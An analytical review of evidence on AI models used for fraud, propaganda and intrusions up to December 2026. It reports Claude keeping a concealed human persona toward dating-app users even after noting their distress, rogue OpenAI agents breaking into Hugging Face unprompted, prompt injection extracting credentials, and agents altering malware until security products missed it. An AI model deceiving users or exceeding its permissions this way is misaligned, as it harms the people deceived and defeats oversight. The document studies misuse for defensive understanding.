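# How general-purpose AI models are used for scams, manipulation and cyber-attacks: the evidence to December 2026

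## What interactive misuse is and how it comes to light

In April 2026, a China-based studio was running more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the messages for about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks, at least 25,000 people talked with more than 4,700 of these invented characters, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's account of misuse it found and stopped.

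Companies build general-purpose AI models, such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, for many legitimate tasks. Interactive misuse is the harm people do by conversing with such a model, directing it over many exchanges, or having it converse with their victims. It includes fraud, covert political propaganda and break-ins to computer systems. The term does not cover a single forged photograph or cloned voice, although scammers use those too. Researchers and companies disagree about how much AI changes these crimes. Some think it mostly speeds up familiar ones, while others think it removes a limit on them by replacing the labour and skill they used to require. Much of the disagreement is about what the available evidence can show, and interpreting that evidence requires some understanding of how the models work.

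### How a model takes instructions

A language model works by continuing text. Developers train it further to follow instructions and keep up a consistent character, as Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues explain in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams. In a chat product, the text that the model works from comes from several sources. The operator (the business or person who built the product) writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which users normally never see. These might tell the model to act as a polite assistant for a bank. The user types messages, and the model may also read material that neither of them wrote, such as a web page, an email or a file.

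All of this reaches the model as text, and developers rely largely on training to teach it which parts to treat as instructions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out the ranking it wants in a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has a level of authority, depending on whether it comes from OpenAI, a developer or a user, and that the model should follow the higher level when two conflict. Material from anywhere else has no authority by default. The first version of the Model Spec, quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, told models to treat instructions inside files and tool outputs "as information rather than instructions to follow". The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October of that year tells models to do what users and developers ask unless the request falls into specific categories that call for a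 refusal or a safer, partial answer.

This ranks instructions by where they come from, but the ranking can't show whether the person behind them is honest. An operator's request to play a warm, single thirty-year-old looks the same in a legitimate companion app as it does in a fraud.

An agent adds the ability to act. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of the criminal underground, describes how this works in coding tools. Developers train a model to produce short commands alongside its prose, such as one that reads a file. A surrounding program finds and runs these commands, and the cycle repeats. An agent is simply a model in a loop with tools, working through a task in many steps with little or no human input between them. This makes a large difference to misuse, because the output can now be a login attempt or a sent email that no person has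 to check first. Agents also read a lot of text written by strangers.

### What providers put in the way

A safeguard is anything a provider uses to prevent misuse. Users most often meet trained refusals, where the model declines a request it recognises as harmful. Adversarial prompting means wording or arranging requests to get round these refusals, and a successful attempt is called a jailbreak. Providers also use classifiers, which are separate programs that label a request or a reply as harmful or harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the research, mentions classifiers designed to detect signs of particular abuses, such as requests for malicious software. Staff and software also monitor account behaviour across many conversations and ban accounts that break the rules.

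These layers differ in how much activity they examine. A check on a single message would find nothing wrong with "How did your interview go?", even when the question is part of a month-long fraud. Gressel and colleagues point out that safeguards generally target explicit harms such as hate speech or illegal acts, and work less well when the intent emerges only from the longer exchange. Account monitoring can examine that longer exchange, but it works after the fact. Even then, OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that scam centres very often respond to a ban by trying to restart with a few changed habits.

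The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that making models refuse questions about computer security also hampers defenders, who need many of the same answers as attackers. Provider monitoring also does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

### Three routes to harm

In the most familiar kind of misuse, a person directs the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, whose members used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to targets, build fake personas and produce images of forged passports and legal notices. They also used it for ordinary office work, including keeping records of employees' debts and disciplinary fines. Those records suggested to OpenAI that some workers were themselves victims of forced labour.

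On the dating apps, the model talked to the victim directly. These two routes are not always distinct. Some of the Cambodian scammers whom OpenAI banned in 2025 pasted their targets' messages into ChatGPT, asked it to continue the conversation as the fake persona, and passed its replies on by hand.

In prompt injection, by contrast, a third party hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Anthropic reports that one criminal used this technique to make an AI company's automated testing system reveal its credentials.

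The route a case took matters because the wrongdoer's relationship to the account differs each time. The Poipet scammers held the accounts and typed the incriminating requests themselves. On the dating apps, the studio held the accounts, but the people it was deceiving did much of the typing, and its system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion product. With prompt injection, the account belongs to the victim, so a ban would penalise the wrong party. Stolen API keys make the wrongdoer harder still to identify. An API key is a secret code that lets software use a model and charges the use to the key's owner, so an attacker using a stolen key looks to the provider like the customer who lost it.

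Scams and computer intrusions also happen in stages, and AI may matter a lot at one stage and hardly at all at another. OpenAI divides a scam into the ping (cold outreach), the zing (stirring up enthusiasm or panic) and the sting (extracting money or valuable information). In an intrusion, the attacker does reconnaissance, finds and exploits a weakness, keeps access, and then carries out the goal of the attack, such as stealing data or destroying systems.

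In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer can spend months building affection or friendship before steering the victim into a fake investment. Many of these scams come from scam compounds, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, run online frauds in shifts, using copied scripts and working to quotas. The claim that "AI ran the scam" could mean that a model sent the first message, chatted with the victim for six weeks, or took the money.

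### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the public detail comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they found and stopped. These reports are especially useful because the companies have the criminals' actual requests, which victims and police rarely see. A well-documented case is good evidence that a type of misuse has happened at least once.

Threat reports are poor evidence of how often misuse happens. They cover only what somebody caught. OpenAI began looking into the Poipet network after a lead from WhatsApp, and it is unclear how long the network would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Each provider sees only the activity on its own services, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat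 activity seldom stays on one platform and sometimes involves more than one AI model. Providers also mostly cannot see what happens to the victims. The Poipet scammers wrote of individuals losing thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not verify.

Hughes and colleagues argue that security companies have clear incentives to present small-scale experiments as a major phenomenon. An AI company's incentives seem more mixed, because a report of misuse advertises its vigilance and the power of its product but also reveals that the product helped criminals. AI companies and security vendors generally keep the underlying data to themselves, as Hughes and colleagues also note, so outsiders can't check how they select the cases they report.

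Counts of banned accounts are no more reliable as evidence than individual cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI risks, warns that these counts reflect how much a company has invested in detection, and that they mix harm that may have occurred with harm that the company prevented. If bans double, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have doubled the staff who look for it.

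Incident investigations start with the harm, such as a hacked network or an emptied bank account, and often can't establish what software the criminal was using. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, raises this problem for fraud in particular in *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*. Occasionally, evidence from an incident can be matched to evidence from an AI developer. In July 2026 Microsoft described a technique for stealing data and delivering malicious software through hotel WiFi, and in September Anthropic linked the technique to a Russian espionage actor that had automated much of its work with Claude.

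Public databases collect such incidents mostly from press coverage, so their counts depend on what the press chooses to report. Growing interest in AI raises the counts, but once AI-assisted fraud becomes routine, a given case is less likely to make the news. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that this underreporting is probably by far the larger effect.

Interviews can teach researchers how a scam compound divides its labour and why its managers want AI, which they couldn't learn from any company's logs. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues spoke with 145 insiders of Southeast Asian scam compounds and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them after traffickers had brought them there, and 30 had held higher posts, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found these people through charities, survivor networks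 and field contacts, and interviewed only those who were safe and stable enough to talk, so any percentage drawn from the interviews describes the interviewees and not the industry. For safety, they made no recordings. Two of the researchers independently sorted the same interview notes and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This suggests that they read the notes consistently, but it doesn't test whether the accounts were true. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so people who left a compound before then could say little about the use of chatbots there.

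Researchers can also study what criminals write online, without interviewing them. Hughes and colleagues draw on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. These posts include failures and complaints that no threat report would feature. The collection misses criminals who don't post, and the study deliberately leaves out serious organised crime and states, which account for many of the most striking cases in the companies' reports. The forum posts and the company reports can therefore suggest opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

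Experiments on people can isolate a cause. Gressel and colleagues had 22 participants text for a week with two partners they believed were human, one of which was a model. Because every participant texted with both partners, differences in how trusting people are cannot easily explain a gap in trust between the two. The sample is small, though, and researchers may not steal from volunteers, so these experiments cannot test the stage of a scam at which people lose their savings.

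Capability tests measure how much help a model will give with misuse. The UK AISI ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 text-based models, with tasks that imitate romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. Law-enforcement experts helped write the marking scheme, which scored whether a fraudster could use the answer directly and whether it improved on a basic web search. Such tests are repeatable and cover many models at once, but they don't show whether criminals would use the models this way. Hughes and colleagues think laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to the criminal underground, where an old ready-made script may be cheaper and work better. Tests can also understate what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly drawn greater hacking ability from some models than pre-release tests had measured.

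Loss statistics measure what most people care about, but they are the hardest to connect to AI. Victims keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear. When the recorded number of attacks rises, the cause may be AI or better detection, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the available sources rarely show which.

### Uplift, and the trouble with "without"

The quantity at issue is uplift, which is how much more harm someone can do with AI than without it. Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The word also has other meanings, which causes some confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that a paper from the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another.

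Uplift is hard to measure because a threat report describes a crime committed with AI, and somebody has to estimate what would have happened without it. If a gang used ordinary translation software before it switched to a chatbot, the uplift may be close to nothing, even if the chatbot now does all of the translating. If the gang had no other way of writing to victims in their language, the uplift is the entire fraud.

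For the same reason, the share of the work done by AI doesn't measure uplift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one developer's finding, from November 2025, that an attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion. That figure doesn't show whether the intrusion would have happened without AI, given more people and more time.

Hughes and colleagues mention a study that found more abusive internet addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release. Many other things changed over the same period, so comparing the years before and after provides only limited evidence of chatbots' effect.

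The best way to measure how much AI helps is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people at random to work with or without AI and compare the results. It is still hard to keep the second group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that search engines now have AI built in, and that participants can go home and ask a chatbot. If AI helps, this makes the measured uplift too small. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration of model, task and participants, which limits how far its result can be generalised. Most volunteers are presumably not criminals, so the result may not hold for people who are.

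Researchers also have to choose a baseline, and the choice can determine the result. The UK AISI compared the models it tested with basic web search. The same answers would look more dangerous compared with what a person could do without tools, and less dangerous compared with what a person could do with a free open-weight model. A company deciding whether to release a new model may reasonably want the open-weight comparison, since that model is already available. A police force asking how AI as a whole has affected fraud needs a comparison with a world without general-purpose models, and will find a larger effect.

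## Two views of how much AI adds

How much AI helps criminals depends on what was holding them back before. The speed-up view is that criminals could already do nearly everything they now do with AI, and AI lets them do it faster. The replacement view is that they were short of labour and skill, and AI supplies both. Few people hold either view without exceptions. Google has published some of the best evidence for each.

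### AI as a faster way to commit familiar crimes

In January 2025, Google found that the hackers and propagandists using its Gemini models had mainly become more productive and had not yet developed new capabilities. OpenAI similarly wrote that October that malicious users "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster.

The fullest defence of this view comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, where Hughes and colleagues study criminals who meet on open forums. They treat these criminals as small start-ups and borrow a model from earlier research on how criminal uses of technology grow. In this model, newcomers first have to get started, which may take skill or money. They then have to scale up a technique that works, and bottlenecks may stop them. Defenders respond, and eventually so many people are doing the same thing that each earns very little. A chatbot that writes text and code helps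 mostly with getting started.

Hughes and colleagues think AI gives even beginners only modest help, because cybercrime was already fairly easy to get into. Since the 2000s, sellers have offered criminal tools as services that customers can use with little technical knowledge, and most attacks reuse scripts and website templates that have circulated for years.

The economic argument for the speed-up view is that writing was never the main constraint on fraud. Besides messages, a fraud needs accounts that platforms don't ban, victims who are paying attention, and a way to launder the stolen money. Suppose that writing takes up a fifth of a gang's working hours. If a model does all of the writing, the same staff can handle at most 25% more victims (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If the gang can launder the proceeds of only ten frauds a month and already commits ten, it gains nothing from the extra capacity.

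Victims' attention is different because all the gangs compete for it. When every gang sends more messages, people grow warier and each message earns less. Some romance scammers on the forums complained about this, and said that lonely people now talk to chatbots instead. People who fill websites with junk to earn advertising money had a similar problem. As search traffic fell, they used models to produce more pages, but each page earned less.

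Developments in 2026 offered a rough test of this argument. From January, many forum members started using Claude for coding, as legitimate programmers did. If coding had been holding them back, their incomes should have risen. Instead, Hughes and colleagues found people announcing that they had finished AI-assisted projects and then complaining that they couldn't make money from them. Prices for software work fell, and some fraudsters were topping up their income with low-paid manual jobs. Over the same months, there was noticeably more discussion of mobile phone farms, which help automated accounts get past platforms' limits on devices. This is what one would expect if content had become cheap to produce but convincing accounts were still scarce.

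### What criminals say to each other

Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 AI-related forum threads posted between November 2022 and December 2025 and read 3,203 of them closely. They later added a second sample running to July 2026. They found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software vulnerability. Products advertised as criminal chatbots attracted excitement and requests for free access, but very few reports of success. One seller eventually admitted that its product was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Coding assistants did help people who could already code, mostly with generic programming tasks.

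Much of the study's case rests on the near absence of forum discussion about using agents to run servers or cash out stolen money. The researchers argue that if this worked, somebody would be selling it, which is reasonable because people sell nearly everything else on these forums. But they also noticed that talk of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, and they suggest this was because the methods had started to work and people no longer needed advice. So a lack of discussion can mean either that a method doesn't work or that it does. The better evidence is that automated criminal logistics never had the early burst of discussion that AI-written articles had.

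The researchers acknowledge that some communities may also have moved to chat services such as Telegram and Discord. Someone with a profitable new method has good reason not to discuss it anywhere.

A second forum study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), compared interest in AI across the stages of fraud. It collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a large dark-web forum, and assigned each community to one of six stages, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds. AI had spread quickly through the communities where people build up knowledge, but the later, operational stages remained "largely untouched", which is roughly what we would expect if the bottleneck argument is right.

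However, the main fraud board had 31,133 posts, compared with 1,626 on the laundering board and 1,476 on the one about attacking banks. People post less about the later stages in general, and those who launder money for a living may not discuss their software in public.

Sundriyal and colleagues also found that 71.6% of users posted about only one stage. If these users are as specialised as their posts, a gang with an excellent chatbot still needs someone who can move the money.

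Hughes and colleagues summarise their advice to governments and industry as "don't panic". They describe two possible futures. In "vibercrime", criminals use AI for odd jobs and coding help, and the business of crime changes little. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person uses AI to do the work of a criminal gang. They think the evidence to mid-2026 looks mostly like vibercrime, with "glimmers" of the Stand-Alone Complex. Their reassurance may not last, because they also expect new criminal markets to appear if legitimate companies learn to automate whole jobs with agents.

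### AI as a substitute for labour and skill

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." It argues that state-backed hackers used to stand apart because they had more skilled people and better tools, and that AI has closed this gap. It describes a politically motivated hacker using stolen API keys, several unconnected criminals, and a state espionage operator. Each kept up attacks on many victims, which Anthropic estimates would have required many skilled operators just a year earlier.

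Anthropic thinks that commentators focus too much on AI inventing ways to break into software, and that the greater risk is that attackers can carry out every stage of an intrusion faster and with fewer resources. The objection that the crimes and methods are old is therefore a weak one. Ten competent hackers using old methods can do far more damage than one, so a single hacker who uses AI to do the work of the other nine may do damage on a new scale.

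Anthropic's cases illustrate its three measures of uplift: speed, scale and depth. For speed, it describes an intruder who went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. For scale, it describes another who collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Depth is less precisely defined, but it seems to mean how much an attacker can do with a target after getting in. For example, a Russian espionage group spent several days working out the design of a drone's vision system from stolen software.

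Good hackers were fast before AI, so these figures suggest uplift only if Anthropic is right about how long the same attacks would have taken a year earlier. That time is an estimate rather than a measurement, though it comes from people who have seen a lot of intrusions.

Supporters of the replacement view can also reply that some of the bottlenecks consist of labour. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to detect their malicious software, which forced the attackers to rebuild it. The Russian group had AI agents that checked whether security products detected its software and modified it until they no longer did. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the extra work back onto defenders, "at least in theory".

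The same might happen to criminal administration. Hughes and colleagues identify the boring work of running a criminal business as a major barrier to growth, and much of it is office work, which general-purpose models do well. By mid-2026 they were seeing some discussion of agents for routine administration and maintenance, but nothing transformative. The calculation about the gang also gives a very different result for other crimes. If conversation takes up four-fifths of the work in a romance-baiting scam, automating all of it would let the same staff handle five times as many victims, provided they can launder five times as much money.

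In May 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, reported that attackers were moving to "industrial-scale" use of AI. Google had seen one group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them. It judged that the resulting collection of attacks would have been impractical to manage without AI. It had also found the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about) that it believed criminals had developed with a model's help.

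"Industrial-scale" describes how much attackers use AI, though, not how much more harm they do with it. The same edition reports that attackers, like everyone else, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting.

The prices criminals pay for access to AI may be a better guide to what they find useful. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that underground demand for stolen logins to Gemini, Claude and AI coding tools rose sharply during 2026, and that average prices more than doubled. This suggests that buyers find the tools useful, but they may want them only for ordinary coding. Prices would also rise if providers became better at shutting down stolen accounts.

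### How the companies' assessments moved

Google's position changed a great deal in under two years, but not steadily. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) said that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains", because some had deployed malicious software that used AI to change its own behaviour while running. The next edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from February 2026, was calmer. It again described "productivity gains" in reconnaissance, deceiving people and writing malicious software, and referred to "early indicators" and proofs of concept. Three months later, Google used the term "industrial-scale".

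The clearest case in the September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: From Prompting to Autonomy* (2026) was a campaign in which attackers used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, with little manual input. SecurityWeek summed up the lesson in its headline, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), which is close to Anthropic's claim of the same month.

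In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that autonomous activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Google had found a system, which it named exploit_agent, that studied software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then attacked computers that had not installed the updates. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe this was the first intrusion that AI carried out with no human involved at any stage.

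Accounts of Google's announcement differ on how much humans were involved. *Google* (Mancini, 2026), an article in the American newspaper The Hill, reports that the company placed the threat at "Stage 5", where AI carries out several stages of an attack and at least one human operator is involved. The accounts are probably compatible. One of the system's files had instructions on where to enter API keys, so somebody set it up, and "end to end" seems to mean that nobody directed the individual steps afterwards. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, but the company found stolen data on the attackers' server, so there were some victims.

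John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group, said in the same announcement that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed weaknesses, "just with much greater speed and scale". That is consistent with the speed-up view. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Google's estimate of how much of an intrusion a machine can carry out unattended changed much more than its opinion of how inventive attackers are.

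Google's view of how much AI adds to propaganda has hardly changed. It reported no breakthrough for influence operations in May 2026, and in September, according to Mitchell, it still saw no major leap, only better productivity in tasks such as translation and inventing personas.

Some of the shift may also come from Google drawing on more sources. The January 2025 analysis examined how attackers used Gemini. The later editions also draw on investigations of hacked companies and on tools that Google doesn't make, and Google found exploit_agent on a server that the attackers had left exposed. More sources would reveal more kinds of misuse, but this can hardly explain a change as large as the one from productivity gains to unattended attacks.

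OpenAI's judgement seems to have changed less, at least on scams. Its 2026 account of the Poipet network still fits the phrase about old playbooks. But Google changed its mind mainly because of intrusions, so the two companies may have been describing different crimes.

OpenAI has had to revise its view of what its models can do. In July 2026 rogue OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. This was not misuse, because no criminal was directing the agents. But it does mean that "old playbooks" should be read as a description of what criminals had got out of OpenAI's models by October 2025, not of the limits of the technology.

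### What the companies gain from each story

AI companies can profit from either view. If criminals would have managed without AI, there is less reason to restrict the companies' products or hold the companies liable for the harm. If AI gives amateurs the capabilities of a state, everyone needs AI to defend themselves, and the same companies sell it. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) advertised Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini, alongside its warning. SecurityWeek points out that Google develops one of the models that attackers use and also works to stop them.

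Hughes and colleagues argue more broadly that frightening claims about AI make the technology look more powerful, which attracts investment and encourages regulation that only large companies can afford to follow. They are writing mainly about predictions of superintelligent AI, but warnings about crime could have the same effects.

It is also convenient for Anthropic that none of the misuse in its report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case in which someone was trying to copy a model. The company says that these models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking. That may be right, but the report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and Mythos was released only in April 2026, so criminals had less time to try it.

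Findings deserve more weight when they don't suit the people reporting them, though a claim isn't false just because its source has an interest in it. Google would sell more security software if attackers were using clever new methods, but it says they mostly aren't. Hughes and colleagues, who are severe critics of the AI industry, found "compelling evidence" that its safeguards make large-scale misuse harder.

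### Where the views part

The most important disagreement about scams is whether a model can replace the workers who talk to victims. One forum user warned that an AI answering messages on its own becomes obvious when someone asks it a complicated question, which would mean it can assist those workers but not replace them. On the dating apps that Anthropic investigated, however, Claude was already writing to customers directly.

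People also disagree about whether models deceive people better than humans do. The replacement view doesn't require that they do. A model only as persuasive as a tired night-shift worker would still change the economics of fraud if it cost much less. A model that deceived people better than humans do would also bring in more money per conversation. Some forum members expect the reverse, that customers will pay extra for a real person as chatbots spread.

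The speed-up view looks strongest for propaganda. A model can produce any number of posts, but it can't make anyone read them, and attention is at least as scarce here as in fraud. Google reported in its May edition that it had not found the articles and other material that propagandists requested from Gemini in circulation. Interactive bots that argue with people one at a time might overcome the problem of reach, but as of September Google had not seen any succeed in a live campaign.

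The two sides are furthest apart on how much skill an intrusion still requires. Hughes and colleagues found beginners complaining that they couldn't get anything useful out of AI tools without expertise, while Anthropic describes lone individuals running campaigns that used to need a team. Both could be accurate if the skill has moved from the person who runs an attack to the person who builds the system that runs it. Anthropic notes that anyone can download frameworks that automate much of an intrusion, and Otto reports that Google has seen such frameworks used against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. But when the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two serious flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most didn't work. Google thought they were probably AI-generated.

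Whether safeguards hold matters to both views. Hughes and colleagues found that by late 2024 a working jailbreak usually lasted a week or less, and that the open-weight models criminals turned to instead were slower and much less useful. If these obstacles are part of the reason AI has changed so little on the forums, then the speed-up view partly describes the effect of safeguards, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason for relaxing them. The view would also become less true if open-weight models improved enough, or if patient users could reliably persuade a model to drop its refusals.

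The last dispute is over whether AI has increased losses. If laundering and victims' attention are the limits, attempts should increase much faster than losses, and the proceeds should stay with gangs that can already move money. If labour and skill were the limits, losses should rise too, and criminals who previously couldn't have carried out the crime should cause more of them.

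## Can a model run a scam by itself?

A general-purpose model can carry on the conversations in a dating fraud without a person writing the messages, and at least one company has used a model this way on tens of thousands of people. Most known operations automate much less, and many use AI for little more than translation. In the documented scams that take large sums, people still do the final persuading.

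### Translation and scripts

In the Poipet network, people ran the conversations and ChatGPT helped them with the wording. OpenAI found that the network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time, and often mixed them. Some members used a dating persona to win a target's trust before bringing up cryptocurrency or gold trading, while others told people they owed fines for serious crimes. The scammers then asked for a deposit or a fee, and for a screenshot of the transfer as proof. Their own messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets.

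Each of these frauds needs its own vocabulary and paperwork, and ChatGPT could supply both in the target's language. That probably made it easier for one worker to move between frauds, although OpenAI describes such switching as normal for organised scam groups. The model doesn't seem to have replaced the workers, because the network was still recruiting them. Its members used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, which promised flights, meals and work permits.

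In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that every scam operation it had banned that year had used AI mainly for scale and efficiency. One Cambodian gang used it to translate a staged conversation. People who answered the gang's text messages could join a WhatsApp group where about six accounts were discussing investments. One posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had produced the entire discussion and translated it from Chinese in a single block. One person could run all the accounts this way, but a gang with a human translator could have done the same, so AI saved them roughly the cost of the translator.

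### A chatbot at the front desk

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency for Indonesian men, very likely run from Cambodia, that automated the start of the conversation. The scammers bought social media advertisements for an escort service called Klub Romantis and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him on to the messaging app Telegram.

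On Telegram, the agency used both automated messages and human workers who used ChatGPT. The receptionist persona became more romantic and explicit, and invited the man to join a dating platform, where an AI-generated feed showed messages congratulating invented clients on winning prizes. Once he trusted the receptionist, a human "mentor" took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete a series of tasks he had to pay for, such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit, each costing more than the last. Finally, the scammers invented extra fees to get one larger payment, which they called the "kill", and blocked him when he had no more money to send.

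The chatbot handled the easiest part of this scheme. Offering a menu takes little conversational skill, and a web form could have collected most of the same answers. Many of the men presumably lost interest at this stage, so a clumsy reply did the agency little harm. By the time a mentor took over, the scammers had some idea of what the man was worth, because they had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target an estimated "kill" value. Reception was only partly automated, since the agency still had a department called the Reception Team.

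OpenAI thinks the agency was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. From their messages, the scammers appeared to be earning thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI attributes much of the response to the targeted advertising, which fits the argument that victims' attention is harder to get than text.

### Software for scam compounds

A scammer who uses an ordinary ChatGPT account has to copy each message from one window to another. Software companies have sold scam compounds tools that remove this step. *Deceptive by Design* (C4ADS, 2026) examines two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that researches conflict and security, investigated the tools with the Associated Press.

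One of the products, KT Smart Translation, translated messages into more than 100 languages inside the scammer's messaging apps and let supervisors read the conversations in Chinese. It also had a role-play chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that stored facts a worker entered about a profession and suggested replies, so that someone with little schooling could pose as an engineer or a banker. Another product, SCRM Champion, gathered conversations from 15 platforms on one screen. It offered automated replies and suggested follow-ups, and it helped scammers pass victims to one another.

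These findings show that scammers could buy automated replies, but not how long any conversation ran without a person. C4ADS worked from interviews, marketing material, a job advertisement for an engineer and the code it could inspect. SCRM Champion's code was encrypted, so the researchers could not identify exactly which models it used. The company behind it, 007TG, announced in December 2025 that it was closing and blamed hackers. DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), one version of the Associated Press story, reports that scammers who bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to the blockchain analysts TRM Labs. That figure is the buyers' income, much of which they might have earned without the tools.

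Some of this software seems designed for managers who expect to keep employing people. 007TG also sold CloudSeven, which took screenshots of workers' computers and used AI to write reports on their behaviour. Translation software can also make human workers more useful. C4ADS points out that a compound whose software can translate every language can recruit people whatever languages they know.

Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a Malayalam speaker from southern India, to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella. Kinetz (2026), in *Four days to make victims fall in love*, reports that on a typical shift he used software built on American AI models to chat with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles. His supervisors carried electric batons and gave him four days to make each victim fall in love. Records he smuggled out show about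 50,000 targets in a month, in at least 17 countries. In his case, AI replaced the language skills the work would have required, so his captors could make him target almost anyone.

### The dating apps

The studio behind the network of dating apps, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, left nearly all the talking to models. Its target customers were in the United States. They swiped through a feed that mixed Claude's profiles with those of real people, and they had no way to tell which was which. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, and customers bought more with in-app coins. The studio therefore earned money by keeping people talking and did not need to steer them towards an investment.

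The studio had told Claude never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos and video calls, and to take every conversation through a fixed sequence of stages. Other parts of the system invented likes and profile visitors, played recorded "video" when no real person was available, and tracked which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including when a customer had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but kept replying as the persona.

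Claude couldn't appear on a live video call or follow a customer back from a real person's social media account, so the studio recruited gig workers by invitation and paid them for each message, call and follow-back. Their main purpose was to convince customers that the app was authentic. They hardly had to write anything, because a small model from another company generated three possible replies to each message and the worker tapped one. Even a customer who had matched with a real person could therefore be reading a model's words.

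If the feed's ratio of three personas to one person also held among the active profiles, nearly 1,600 people worked alongside the 4,700 personas. That would be a large workforce for an automated business, although some may have worked only a few minutes a day. The studio needed people mostly for their faces and social media accounts, which fits the shortage of convincing accounts that Hughes and colleagues noticed on the forums.

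The studio also used AI for most of the remaining work. Claude helped build the apps, an image-editing model made the profile pictures, and the small model that suggested replies also scored faces for attractiveness. In 2025 Anthropic had found a simpler scheme, a Telegram bot that generated dating messages for other scammers to send, whereas the 2026 network sent Claude's messages straight to the customers.

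### How many people would it take?

Claude's personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. That is roughly 500 for each of the 4,700 personas, or 36 a day, and about 94 for each of the 25,000 customers, or nearly seven a day. Anthropic gives both headcounts as minimums, so the true averages may be lower. If many customers left after a few messages, as seems likely, others must have exchanged several hundred.

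A worker who sent one message a minute for twelve hours a day with no days off, as a compound might demand, would send 10,080 messages in two weeks (60 × 12 × 14). At that rate, the studio would have needed about 234 workers to send the same 2.36 million messages. With eight-hour shifts and free weekends, it would have needed about 490. The rate of one message a minute is a guess, and if workers managed two, both estimates would halve. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 2.36 million includes what the customers wrote. If they wrote half of it, that would also halve the estimates.

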